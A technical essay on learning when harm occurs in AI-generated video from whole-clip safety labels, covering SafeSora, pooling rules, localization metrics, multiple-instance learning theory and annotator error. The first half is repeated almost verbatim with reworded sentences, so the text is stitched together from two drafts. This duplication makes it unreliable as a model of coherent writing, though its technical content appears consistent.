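# Localizing when harm occurs in generated video from clip-level safety labels

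## One safety label for a whole video clip

Text-to-video models generate short clips from written prompts, and some of those clips show injury, sexual content, abuse or other material that developers and platforms want to keep out of circulation. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven generators on 780 prompts with harmful intent. The share of prompts that produced a harmful clip ranged from 10 percent for the safest generator to 40 percent for the least safe. To deal with such clips, developers train two kinds of model on human judgements. Moderation models flag harmful clips, while reward models score clips so that developers can rank them or train a generator to produce clips that score higher. The human judgements usually cover each clip as a whole. Finding when the harm starts and ends is a separate task called temporal localization. Learning to do this from whole-clip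 judgements is a form of weak supervision, which means training a model on labels that are coarser than the predictions it should make.

Suppose a generator receives the prompt "a chef chops carrots in a sunny kitchen" and returns a five-second video at 24 frames per second, or 120 frames. The chef chops for three seconds. Then the knife cuts into a finger, and an open wound fills the picture for six frames, a quarter of a second. The rest of the clip shows a finished salad. This example is invented, but its length is typical. The data set behind *FIRM-Video* (2026) holds 29,348 clips from more than 20 generators, with a median length of 3.3 seconds, and most of the clips last between one and six seconds.

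An annotator who watches the chef clip ticks a box for violence and injury. If the clip is one of a pair, the annotator also marks the other clip as safer. The annotator saw the harm occur between 3.00 and 3.25 seconds and could have pointed to it, but the form has no field for the time. A model trained on these labels therefore receives a single safety label for all 120 frames.

### What SafeSora's annotators recorded

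SafeSora, a data set of generated video, contains both kinds of whole-clip judgement. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated 57,333 clips from 14,711 prompts, a little under half of which came from real users of video generators. A team of 28 full-time annotators judged the clips.

Annotators first tagged each clip and its prompt as a pair, using twelve harm categories, among them sexual content, animal abuse, child abuse, violence and gore, and terrorism, with a catch-all for anything else. They could choose more than one category. About 76 percent of the pairs received no tag, and about 24 percent received at least one. Reducing these tags to a single bit, harmful if there are any and safe otherwise, gives a clip-level label.

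Annotators then compared two clips made from the same prompt and chose the safer one, which gives a clip-level preference. SafeSora has 51,691 of these paired annotations. A preference can distinguish between clips that have the same harm tags. In one example from the annotators' guidelines, both clips show a naked woman and carry the sexual-content tag, but the less explicit clip counts as safer. Annotators had to choose one clip in every pair, so a preference alone doesn't prove that either clip contains harm. For a prompt about a woman and a horse covered in flowers, both clips are labeled safe, and one is still marked as safer. When a clip with a harm tag was judged safer than a clip without one, Dai and colleagues treated the comparison as noise and marked it invalid.

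Annotators judged the prompt and the clip together because the same pictures can mean different things. A man holding a syringe might be a doctor, but if the prompt asked for a man injecting himself with drugs, SafeSora's guidelines count the combination as harmful. It is unclear what a timestamp would mark in such a case, since the pictures alone do not contain the harm.

Each finished record contains the prompt, the text actually given to the generator, the two clips, twelve tags per clip and the preferences, but not when in a clip any harm occurs. That omission may have seemed minor in 2024, when two of the project's open generators, Hotshot-XL and VideoCrafter2, produced clips of 8 and 16 frames. Dai and colleagues trained a moderation model on the tags and a harmlessness model on the preferences, giving each eight frames per clip. The moderation model agreed with human judgement on 82.94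 percent of test cases, and the harmlessness model agreed with annotators' preferences 72.41 percent of the time. Both figures measure agreement on whole generated clips, so a model could reach them while relying on the wrong frames.

No newer safety preference set seems to have replaced SafeSora. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey published in October 2026, list twenty data sets for training and aligning video generators, and SafeSora is the only one of the twenty that they describe as holding safety preferences. (Their list also includes one set that marks where and when a clip goes wrong, DAVID-X, but its 747 entries concern visual defects.) A survey can miss things, of course, and several other collections do touch on safety:

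- MJ-Bench-Video, from Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-VIDEO*, has 5,421 pairs of generated clips and treats safety as one of five aspects. It improves on SafeSora in one respect, because annotators may answer "same". But it is about a tenth of the size, and 1,496 of its pairs come from SafeSora itself.
- *VisionReward* (2024) puts safety and emotion together as one of nine dimensions for video, with 4 of the 64 checklist questions.
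- The 182,000-item training set of *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) is much larger, but annotators flagged unsafe clips and the researchers removed them, which makes it useless for learning what harm looks like.
- SafeWatch-Bench, from Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, has two million real and generated clips in six harm categories. It offers tags and explanations, with no safety preferences between clips. AI models wrote the annotations, going through each video event by event, and people checked samples.

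SafeSora is still the main resource for human safety preferences on generated video. SafeWatch-Bench looks like a successor based on size alone, but in *SafeLens*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) found several wrong labels in a random sample and report that only 6.5 percent of the data is public.

### Who needs the timing

A moderator who only has to block clips doesn't need to know when the harm occurs. Recent moderation models serve that purpose. For example, *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) prompts its model for some reasoning and then one true-or-false value per harm category for the entire video.

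Explaining a decision takes more than a single label. Nahin and colleagues argue that a safe-or-unsafe output is too little for enforcing nuanced platform policies. Chen and colleagues, whose own model adds a description of the video and a written justification, make a similar complaint about classifiers that give no reasons. But a justification can mention a wound without including when it appears, and a human reviewer who wants to check the decision must then watch the whole clip. With a timestamp, the reviewer can go straight to the third second of the chef clip.

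Trimming is the most demanding of the moderator's jobs because it requires the whole harmful span, from the first harmful moment to the last. A pointer to any moment in the wound shot is good enough for an explanation, but an editor who uses only that pointer to make cuts may leave bloody frames in the clip.

The developer's problem is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a clip account for the judgement on the whole. Dai and colleagues used their models to tune a generator. For each prompt they produced several clips, scored each one for helpfulness and harmlessness, kept the top scorers and trained the generator further on those. Each clip gets a single combined score, so if the chef clip is rejected, all 120 frames are rejected with it, and the score doesn't distinguish the frames that show the wound from those that show the carrots.

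In that experiment, the tuned generator's clips shifted clearly towards helpfulness but only slightly towards harmlessness. Dai and colleagues call their algorithm basic and inefficient and say that it struggled with the conflict between the two goals. Either problem could explain the small shift towards harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the lack of timestamps mattered.

### Three shapes of harm

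How much timing matters, and how hard it is to recover, depends on how the harm sits in the clip.

The harm in the chef clip is a *brief moment*, lasting only a few frames with harmless material before and after. A fist fight that runs for four of the five seconds is a *sustained event*. Almost any frame of the fight would show the harm, so a localizer mostly has to find where the fight starts and ends.

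*Compositional harm* arises from the order or combination of segments that are each harmless alone. For example, a man stirs powder into a glass, and in the next shot a child drinks from it. Potter and colleagues include a category in their safety tests for content that becomes harmful only when seen in sequence. They also test for rapid flashing, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy and which no still frame reveals. Whether flashing counts as compositional depends on the length of the segments, because a one-second segment contains several flashes and is harmful by itself, while a two-frame segment contains at most a change of brightness.

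SafeSora doesn't count how often each shape occurs. However, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few still frames from each clip and found that its harm labels agreed well with the annotators'. They suggest that one frame is enough to answer most of the labelling questions. If so, compositional harm is rare in SafeSora. I would not assume the same of longer clips, since 8 or 16 frames leave little room for a sequence of events.

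## One safety label for a whole video clip

Text-to-video models turn written prompts into short clips, some of which show injury, sexual content, abuse or other material that developers and platforms want to keep out of circulation. In *VMDT*, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave seven generators 780 prompts with harmful intent. The safest generator produced harmful clips for 10 percent of the prompts, and the least safe did so for 40 percent. Developers use human judgements to train moderation models, which flag harmful clips, and reward models, which score clips so that developers can rank them or train a generator towards higher scores. These judgements usually cover each clip as a whole. Finding when the harm starts and ends is a separate task called temporal localization. Learning to do it from whole-clip judgements is a form of weak supervision, which means training on labels that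 are coarser than the desired predictions.

Suppose a generator receives the prompt "a chef chops carrots in a sunny kitchen" and returns five seconds of video at 24 frames per second, or 120 frames. The chef chops for three seconds. Then the knife cuts into a finger, and an open wound fills the picture for six frames, or a quarter of a second. The rest of the clip shows a finished salad. Five seconds is an ordinary length for a generated clip. In the data set behind *FIRM-Video* (2026), which holds 29,348 clips from more than 20 generators, the median clip lasts 3.3 seconds and most last between one and six.

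An annotator who watches the chef clip ticks a box for violence and injury. If the clip is one of a pair, the annotator also marks the other clip as safer. The annotator saw when the harm occurred and could have marked it as "3.00 to 3.25 seconds", but the form has no field for the time. A model trained on these annotations therefore receives one safety label for all 120 frames.

### What SafeSora's annotators recorded

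*SafeSora*, a data set of generated video, includes both kinds of whole-clip judgement (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It contains 57,333 clips generated from 14,711 prompts, a little under half of which came from real users of video generators. A team of 28 full-time annotators judged the clips.

Annotators first tagged each clip and its prompt together, using twelve harm categories that included sexual content, animal abuse, child abuse, violence and gore, and terrorism, with a catch-all for anything else. They could choose more than one category. About 76 percent of the pairs received no tags, and about 24 percent received at least one. Reducing the tags to a single bit, harmful if there are any and safe otherwise, gives a clip-level label.

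Annotators then compared two clips made from the same prompt and chose the safer one, which gives a clip-level preference. SafeSora has 51,691 of these paired annotations. A preference can distinguish clips that have the same harm tags. In one worked example from the annotators' guidelines, both clips show a naked woman and carry the sexual-content tag, and the less explicit clip counts as safer. Annotators had to choose even when both clips were safe. For a prompt about a woman and a horse covered in flowers, both clips are labeled safe, but one is still recorded as safer, so a preference alone doesn't show that either clip contains harm. Dai and colleagues treated a comparison as noise and marked it invalid if a clip with a harm tag was chosen as safer than a clip without one.

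Annotators judged the prompt and the clip together because the same pictures can mean different things with different prompts. A man holding a syringe might be a doctor, but if the prompt asked for a man injecting himself with drugs, Dai and colleagues count the combination as harmful. It is hard to see what a timestamp would mark here, since the pictures alone do not contain the harm.

Each finished record holds the prompt, the text actually given to the generator, the two clips, twelve tags per clip and the preferences, but no timestamps. Their absence may have seemed a small loss in 2024, when two of the project's open generators, Hotshot-XL and VideoCrafter2, produced clips of 8 and 16 frames. The team trained a moderation model on the tags and a harmlessness model on the preferences, giving each eight frames per clip. The moderation model agreed with human judgement on 82.94 percent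 of test cases, and the harmlessness model agreed with annotators' preferences 72.41 percent of the time. Both figures measure agreement on whole generated clips, so a model could reach them while reacting to the wrong frames.

No newer safety preference set seems to have replaced SafeSora. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, a survey from October 2026, list twenty data sets for training and aligning video generators, and SafeSora is the only one of the twenty that they describe as holding safety preferences. (Their list also includes one set that marks where and when a clip goes wrong, DAVID-X, but its 747 entries concern visual defects.) A survey can miss things, of course, and several other collections do touch on safety:

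- MJ-Bench-Video, from Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MJ-VIDEO*, has 5,421 pairs of generated clips and treats safety as one of five aspects. It improves on SafeSora in one respect, because annotators may answer "same". But it is about a tenth of the size, and 1,496 of its pairs come from SafeSora itself.
- *VisionReward* (2024) puts safety and emotion together as one of nine dimensions for video, with 4 of the 64 checklist questions.
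- The 182,000-item training set of *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) is much larger, but annotators flagged unsafe clips and the researchers removed them, which makes it useless for learning what harm looks like.
- SafeWatch-Bench, from Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, has two million real and generated clips in six harm categories. It offers tags and explanations, with no safety preferences between clips. AI models wrote the annotations, going through each video event by event, and people checked samples.

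SafeSora is still the main resource for human safety preferences on generated video. SafeWatch-Bench looks like its natural successor in size, but *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) reports several wrong labels in a random sample and says that only 6.5 percent of the data is public.

### Who needs the timing

A moderator who only has to block clips doesn't need to know when the harm occurs. Recent moderation models serve that purpose. For example, *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) prompts the model to give some reasoning and then one true-or-false value per harm category for the entire video.

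A single safety label doesn't explain the decision behind it. Nahin and colleagues argue that a safe-or-unsafe output is not enough to enforce nuanced platform policies. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize classifiers that give no reasons, and their own model adds a description of the video and a written justification. But a justification can mention a wound without giving the time it appears, and a human reviewer must then watch the whole clip to check the decision. With a time attached, the reviewer can go straight to the third second of the chef clip.

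Trimming is the moderator's most demanding job because it requires finding the whole harmful span, from the first harmful moment to the last. To explain a clip's safety label, it is enough to identify any moment in a shot of a wound, but an editor who uses only that moment to decide where to cut may leave some bloody frames in.

The developer has a different problem, which is to work out which parts of a clip account for the judgement on the whole. This is called credit assignment. Dai and colleagues used their models to tune a generator. For each prompt they produced several clips, scored each one for helpfulness and harmlessness, combined the two scores into one, and trained the generator further on the clips that scored highest. If the chef clip scores too low, all 120 frames are left out, and the score doesn't distinguish the frames that show the wound from those that show only carrots.

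In that experiment, the tuned generator's clips shifted clearly towards helpfulness but only slightly towards harmlessness. The team call their algorithm basic and inefficient, and say that it handled the conflict between the two goals poorly. Either problem could explain the weak result even if missing timestamps played no part, so the results should not be read as evidence on timing.

### Three shapes of harm

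How much timing matters, and how hard it is to recover, depends on how the harm sits in the clip.

The harm in the chef clip is a *brief moment*, lasting only a few frames with harmless material before and after. A fist fight that lasts four seconds of a five-second clip is a *sustained event*. Almost any frame of the fight would show the harm, so a localizer mainly needs to find when the fight starts and ends.

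*Compositional harm* arises from the order or combination of segments that are each harmless alone. For example, a man stirs powder into a glass in one shot, and a child drinks from it in the next. Potter and colleagues include a category in their safety tests for content that becomes harmful only when viewed in sequence. They also test for rapid flashing, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy and can't be detected from a single frame. Whether flashing counts as compositional depends on the length of the segments, because a one-second segment contains several flashes and is harmful by itself, while a two-frame segment contains at most a change of brightness.

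SafeSora has no count of how often each shape occurs. However, Dai and colleagues found that when they gave GPT-4o a handful of still frames from each clip, its harm labels agreed well with those of the annotators. They suggest that one frame is enough to answer most of the labelling questions. If so, compositional harm is rare in SafeSora. It may not be rare in longer clips, since 8 or 16 frames leave little room for a sequence of events.

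### Bags, segment scores and pooling

The standard way to locate harmful moments using clip-level labels is multiple-instance learning (MIL), which learns from labels on groups of items when the individual items have none. A group is called a *bag*, and each item in it is an *instance*. Here, the clip is the bag and its segments, each lasting from a few frames to about a second, are the instances.

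A model gives segment *i* a *segment score* $s_i$, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more harmful. A *pooling rule* then combines the *n* segment scores into one clip score *S*, which the developer can compare with the annotator's label. Training adjusts the model until the clip scores fit the labels. A localizer uses the segment scores, which are a by-product of this training.

Cut the chef clip into 20 segments of a quarter-second each. Suppose the model gives the wound 0.9 and each of the other nineteen segments 0.05. The clip score then depends heavily on the rule:

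| Pooling rule | Formula | Score of the chef clip |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $S = \max_i s_i$ | 0.90 |
| Mean | $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$ | 0.09 |
| Top-*k* mean | $S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in T_k} s_i$, where $T_k$ is the set of the *k* highest-scoring segments | 0.26 for *k* = 4 |
| Attention-weighted mean | $S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i s_i$, with $a_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i a_i = 1$ | 0.56 if the wound has weight 0.6 and the rest share 0.4 equally |

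In the attention-weighted mean, the model learns the weights $a_i$ along with the scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the maximum and the attention-weighted mean with these particular weights flag the clip, and the other two rules do not.

Moderation work also uses pooling, under other names. To test moderation models that accept only still images, Chen and colleagues ran them on frames from each video and flagged the video if any frame was flagged, which is maximum pooling on yes-or-no scores. Within their own model, they average the relevance of every small patch of the sampled frames to a given safety policy and use the result as the video's relevance to that policy.

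### How to score a localizer

Testing a localizer takes videos for which somebody has marked the true times, even if training used none. Three measures are common.

*Frame-level AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful frame scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

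*Average precision* is calculated from a list of frames sorted from highest to lowest score. For each harmful frame, it takes the share of frames from the top of the list through that frame that are harmful, then averages those shares. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the proportion of harmful frames, which is 5 percent in the chef clip.

AUC and average precision can differ sharply when harm is rare. Suppose a localizer ranks six harmless frames of the chef clip first, the six wound frames next and everything else below. Its AUC is 0.95, but its average precision is 0.35. Average precision better reflects the experience of a reviewer, who would see six harmless frames before reaching a wound. Some papers also report average precision for whole clips, which does not measure how well a localizer identifies when harm occurs.

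*Temporal IoU* (intersection over union) is the length of the overlap between the predicted and true intervals, divided by the length of their union. If a localizer marks 2.75 to 3.50 seconds in the chef clip, the overlap is 0.25 seconds and the union is 0.75 seconds, so the temporal IoU is 0.33. Localization papers often count a prediction as correct when its IoU passes a threshold such as 0.5, and then compute average precision over predicted intervals instead of frames. Marking the entire chef clip as harmful, which is all that the annotator's label directly supports, would give a temporal IoU of 0.05.

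## What a whole-clip label says about single moments

No pooling rule can recover timing that the labels do not imply, so the place to begin is with what a label implies before anyone chooses a model. Much of the work on multiple-instance learning relies on the *standard multiple-instance assumption*. Each segment is either harmful or harmless, and a clip is harmful if and only if at least one of its segments is. If $y_i = 1$ for a harmful segment and $y_i = 0$ for a harmless one, the clip's label is

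$$Y = \max_i y_i.$$

Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, illustrate the setting with keychains and a locked door. A keychain is useful if any of its keys opens the door, so someone told only that a keychain is useful still doesn't know which key opens the door.

Foulds and Frank stress that the assumption is asymmetric, as the chef clip shows. If the clip is cut into 20 segments, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to mark them as harmful or harmless. A safe label would leave only the one in which every segment is harmless, while a harmful label rules out only that one and leaves 1,048,575. Even if the developer knows that the harm is a single unbroken span, 210 spans are possible.

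Safe clips are therefore more informative than harmful ones, even though they contain none of the harm that the localizer is supposed to find, because they show what can be ruled out. If other clips of chefs chopping carrots are safe, then chopping is harmless, and so are knives, kitchens and salads if they appear in safe clips too. That leaves the wound as the harmful part of the chef clip. Harmful clips are still needed, since they contain the harm to be found, but a collection with only harmful clips is useless for this purpose. In *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, Sabato and Tishby (2011) give the extreme case, in which every bag contains one positive and one negative instance. Every bag is then labeled positive, so the labels give no way to tell the two kinds of instance apart.

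The assumption is false for some harms. In an example from Foulds and Frank, a photograph of a beach must contain both sand and water, because sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be an ocean. Compositional harm similarly comes from a combination of elements that may each be harmless alone. The assumption also fails when the harm depends on the prompt, as it sometimes does in SafeSora, because a harmful clip may then contain no harmful segment.

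### How annotators might judge a whole clip

The standard assumption describes an annotator who reacts only to the worst moment. That is a reasonable way to label a clip, but an annotator might instead add up the harm over time, average it, or remember mainly the worst moment and the ending.

These rules can rank the same clips differently by safety. Three clips serve as an example. The first is the chef clip with the scores used earlier, 0.9 for the wound and 0.05 for each of the other 19 segments. The second is a re-edited version that ends on the wound, and the third is a five-second shoving match that scores 0.5 throughout.

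| Annotator's rule | Chef clip | Chef clip ending on the wound | Shoving match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Total over time | 1.85 | 1.85 | 10.00 |
| Average over time | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Mean of worst moment and ending | 0.475 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

An annotator who goes by the worst moment prefers the shoving match to either chef clip, while one who adds or averages across moments prefers both chef clips. Adding and averaging can disagree only when the clips differ in length. Under the last rule, moving the same quarter-second of wound to the end reverses the choice.

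Psychologists have studied how people sum up an experience that unfolds over time, although they were not studying harm labels. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short films, some pleasant and some aversive. Each of the twelve test films had a long version and a short version, which was roughly the first third of the long one. Viewers used a slider to report how they felt from second to second, then marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line. For the pleasant films, tripling the average length from 36.5 to 110.5 seconds moved the average mark from 49.7 to 52.9, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Across both kinds of film, length had a small effect, and changes in moment-to-moment feeling accounted for all of it. Fredrickson and Kahneman concluded that people take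 a weighted average of a few remembered snapshots and give duration little weight.

They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that is a little closer to annotation, because participants judged somebody else's discomfort from a series of ratings at five-minute intervals. The worst and last ratings, weighted equally, accounted for 94 percent of the variance in the overall judgements, and duration added 3 percent. Participants reliably judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. This is strong evidence that they did not add up the ratings, since the totals are 19 and 15. It is weaker evidence that they relied on the worst and last ratings, because the plain average also falls, from 5 to 4.75, so averaging would give the same order.

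Later studies have not removed that ambiguity. In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between overall judgements and the peak and end of an experience. The average predicted overall judgements about as well, and duration had essentially no effect. Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. Scharbert, Back and colleagues (2025) describe some studies that found only a peak effect or only an end effect, and others that found neither after controlling for the average. The most relevant idea for harm may come from *The Retrospective Evaluation of Positive and Negative Affect* (Ganzach and Yaor, 2019), which predicted that negative judgements would follow the peak more closely than positive ones do, and the ending less closely, because people remember negative information better. If safety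 judgements behave the same way, the worst-moment rule is a decent approximation.

Applying these findings to safety labels is a large extrapolation. The viewers reported their own feelings, not whether a film broke a rule. Fredrickson and Kahneman also chose films whose content barely changed from start to finish, so their experiment didn't test anything like a wound that appears for only six frames.

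The wording of the annotator's task probably matters more than general habits of memory. Scharbert, Back and colleagues found in their own data that peak and end effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific. A harm tag answers a fairly specific question, such as whether the clip contains violence. One violent moment is enough for a yes, which fits the standard assumption well. "Which clip is safer?" is a global question, and any of the four rules could produce the answer.

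Reward modelling has mostly assumed that people judge a sequence by adding up independent judgements of each step, although adding is the rule with the least support from psychology. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, point out that this assumption could fail because of limited memory or the peak-end habit. They built models that carry information forward from earlier steps and tested them on labels computed by a program. The models worked, but computed labels can't show which rule people follow.

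### When two shots always appear together

Even if every annotator follows the worst-moment rule and never makes a mistake, clip labels may not be enough to determine when the harm occurs.

A training set might contain 100 harmful clips, each showing a weapon and, a second later, an injury, and 100 safe clips showing neither. If only the injury is harmful by the annotators' standards, a scorer that gives high scores only to injuries will fit all 200 labels, but so will one that reacts only to weapons or one that reacts to both. Under maximum pooling, the three scorers produce identical clip scores, so training on these clips cannot favour the correct one. However, they mark different moments as harmful, and the scorer that reacts only to weapons marks the wrong second in every harmful clip.

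More clips of the same kind would not help. Clips that contain one shot without the other would:

| Additional clip | Scorer reacts to weapons only | Scorer reacts to injuries only | Scorer reacts to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon without injury, safe | Contradicted | Fits | Contradicted |
| Injury without weapon, harmful | Contradicted | Fits | Fits |
| Weapon without injury, harmful | Fits | Contradicted | Fits |
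| Injury without weapon, safe | Fits | Contradicted | Contradicted |

In this example the annotators would produce clips of the kinds in the top two rows. A single safe clip of a hunter cleaning a rifle shows that the weapon is harmless, which leaves only the injury. A harmful clip of a scraped knee shows that injuries are harmful, but the weapon could be harmful as well. This is the same asymmetry as before, and it suggests that a developer who wants to improve a localizer cheaply should look for safe clips that resemble harmful ones. Such clips are easy to generate by running the same prompt several times. In SafeSora, more than a quarter of the prompts have at least five different clips, and some of those presumably show the weapon without the injury.

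Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, illustrate the same point with spoons and forks. If the two always appear together in photographs, a learner can't tell from labels on whole photographs which object is the spoon. The learner needs a photograph of a fork alone, labeled as having no spoon.

### What theory proves about learning segment labels

Learning theorists call a task learnable if an algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably find a rule whose error is below any level chosen in advance. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) gives the classic positive result for multiple-instance learning. It shows that if all the instances in every bag come independently from one common distribution, learning from bags is no harder than learning from individually labeled instances with a particular kind of label error.

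If we take one random segment from each clip and give it the clip's label, a harmful segment always gets the correct label, because its presence makes the clip harmful. A harmless segment gets the wrong label whenever another segment in the clip is harmful. The only errors are therefore harmless segments labelled harmful, and independence between segments makes every harmless segment equally likely to be mislabelled.

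For example, suppose 5 percent of all segments are harmful and each clip has 20 segments. For any harmless segment, the other 19 in its clip are all harmless with probability $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$, so a harmless segment is in a harmful clip 62 percent of the time, while a harmful segment always is. Given enough clips, an algorithm can detect that difference. With 100 segments per clip, though, harmless segments would be in harmful clips more than 99 percent of the time, and detecting the difference would take far more data.

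Video does not satisfy the independence assumption. Neighbouring segments show the same room and the same people, and an injury is more likely a second after a weapon appears. Sabato and Tishby call the assumption "very limiting" for similar reasons, and drop it. They prove that the number of labeled bags needed to learn a good bag classifier grows only logarithmically with bag size, which is encouraging for moderating long clips. But they say their result doesn't extend to classifying single instances, and their all-positive example shows why it can't in general.

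Doran and Ray found a condition under which it can. Harmful segments must never appear in safe clips, and every kind of harmless segment must turn up in a safe clip at least some fraction $\gamma$ of the time that it turns up at all. Segments within a clip may depend on one another. The number of segments needed, each carrying the label of its clip, is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(d\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

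where $\varepsilon$ is the segment error that the developer will tolerate, $\delta$ is the chance of failing to achieve it, and $d$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The important quantity is $\gamma$. Blum and Kalai's setting is a special case in which $\gamma$ is the same for all harmless segments, 0.38 in the example above. If weapons appear in safe clips only 1 percent of the time, $\gamma$ is at most 0.01, and the bound is large. If they never do, $\gamma$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

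The algorithm in the proof chooses among classifiers that mark no segment of any safe clip as harmful, and picks one that marks as many segments of harmful clips as possible. The theorem shows how much data is sufficient, but finding that classifier can take an impractical amount of computation. Ranking segments is easier. Doran and Ray show that, under the same condition, a developer can give every segment the label of its clip, train an ordinary classifier, and still expect harmful segments to score above harmless ones. Their experiments on 55 data sets from many fields supported this.

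### Accurate on clips, wrong about moments

Doran and Ray prove that, under maximum pooling, the clip error is at most the number of segments times the segment error. With 20 segments per clip and a segment error of 0.5 percent, at most 10 percent of clips are misclassified.

Accurate clip labels do not guarantee accurate segment labels. The scorer that reacts to weapons has perfect clip accuracy but points to the wrong shot. A scorer can also find the right event and miss most of it. In the fist fight that fills four of five seconds, 16 of the 20 segments are harmful. A scorer that flags only one segment, with a clear punch, gets the clip right but 15 of the 20 segments wrong. Training with maximum pooling does not correct these misses, because finding the other 15 would not change the clip score.

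The network's design also contributes to the gap. Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, analysed five ways of pooling. Many networks blend the features of all the instances (the numbers that describe each one) and predict from the blend. Such a network can learn to classify bags without learning what a single positive instance looks like. Jang and Kwon argue that when instances depend on each other, only one of the five designs is learnable for instances. It scores each instance from its own features and then applies attention weights to the scores, like the attention-weighted mean introduced earlier.

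Their experiment on synthetic bags built from images of handwritten digits shows that choosing a network by its bag score can select the worst localizer. TransMIL, a network that repeatedly mixes information between instances, had the highest AUC on bags, 0.962, but only 0.537 on instances, barely better than guessing. A simpler attention network scored 0.952 on bags and 0.732 on instances. The recommended design scored slightly lower on bags, at 0.946, but its 0.952 on instances made it the only one of the three with reliable instance scores.

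Jang and Kwon ran a related test on synthetic web-traffic data, in which order matters as it does in video. They added a component that reads the sequence in order. When its output went into the prediction for each time step, a measure of how well the network ranked the relevant steps fell from 0.676 to 0.523. When the output affected only the attention weights, the measure rose to 0.714. This suggests that, for video, context is useful for deciding how much weight to give a segment, but including it in the segment's own score is risky.

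Jang and Kwon's theorems define instance error by comparing each instance's prediction with its bag's label, not with the instance's own true label. The experiments use true instance labels, so they are a better reason to follow the advice. No network design makes it possible to determine whether the weapon or the injury is harmful when the two always appear together, because the labels would be the same either way.

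### When the annotator misses the harm

The examples so far have assumed correct labels, but annotators can make mistakes. The wound in the chef clip is visible for only a quarter of a second, so an annotator who looks away at that moment would miss it and label the clip safe. Under the standard assumption, that label implies that all 20 segments are harmless, including any that show the wound.

Labeling a harmless clip as harmful does less damage than the opposite mistake. The label implies only that at least one segment is harmful, and other safe clips can still show that carrots and kitchens are not. Doran and Ray's guarantee for segments allows for clips labeled harmful that contain no harmful segment, but not for clips labeled safe that contain one. Applied literally, their algorithm would have to treat one overlooked wound in a safe clip as proof that similar wounds are harmless. But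 ordinary training minimizes an average penalty, so a few bad labels among thousands may have little effect.

However, annotators are unlikely to miss harms at random, which makes the missed harms more damaging than their number alone would imply. Suppose that 1,000 clips contain a quarter-second wound. In 600 of them a bandaged hand appears afterwards, and annotators notice it and label all 600 correctly. The other 400 have no bandage, and annotators miss the wound in half of them. As a result, 80 percent of the clips with a wound are labeled harmful. If bandages appear nowhere else in the data, 100 percent of the clips with a bandage are labeled harmful. A scorer trained on these labels will tend to rank the harmless bandage above the wound. With perfect labels, the two would tie in the 600 clips that contain both, and the other 400 would favor the wound.

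Separate harm categories also create false safe labels. Dai and colleagues suggest that SafeSora's annotators may have stopped looking for less obvious tags once they had found the most suitable one. A clip with a brief glimpse of drug use and a long fight might then carry only the violence tag. The clip would still be correctly labeled as harmful overall, but a developer training a separate localizer for drugs would wrongly treat it as a safe example.

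SafeSora had some protection against careless errors, since a quality-control department reviewed the annotations and the researchers spot-checked 20 percent of them. It is unclear how often harm this brief gets past such checks. A developer who can recheck only some clips should probably choose those labeled safe in which one segment scores much higher than the rest, because a false safe label does the most harm and a sharp peak is a plausible sign of one. This will not find every mistake, because if annotators missed a certain kind of wound often enough, the scorer will have learned to give it a low score and those clips will have no peak.

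## Training a segment scorer on clips labelled harmful or safe

A training procedure can fail to locate harm even when the clip labels contain enough information to do so. Most procedures for this task come from research on surveillance video. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced UCF-Crime, a data set of 1,900 videos totalling 128 hours. Half of the videos show one of 13 kinds of event, such as robbery, arson or a road accident, and the other half show ordinary activity. Each of the 1,610 training videos has one label for the whole video, while annotators marked the first and last frames of each event in the test videos.

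Surveillance researchers call these events anomalies. Some, such as arrests, are not harmful, but they play the same role in training as harm does in moderation. The videos last about four minutes on average, far longer than most generated clips.

### From a clip label to a corrected score

Training repeats the following loop thousands of times.

1. Cut the clip into segments. Sultani and colleagues cut every video into 32 equal segments, whatever its length.
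2. Turn each segment into features. A network pretrained on video converts every run of 16 frames into 4,096 numbers, and averaging the runs gives the features of the segment. This network stays fixed.
3. Score each segment. A small network with three layers converts the features into a number between 0 and 1.
4. Pool the segment scores into a clip score.
5. Compare the clip score with the label. A formula called a *loss* gives a larger number the more the two disagree.
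6. Send the error back. An algorithm works out how the loss would change with each weight in the scoring network, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

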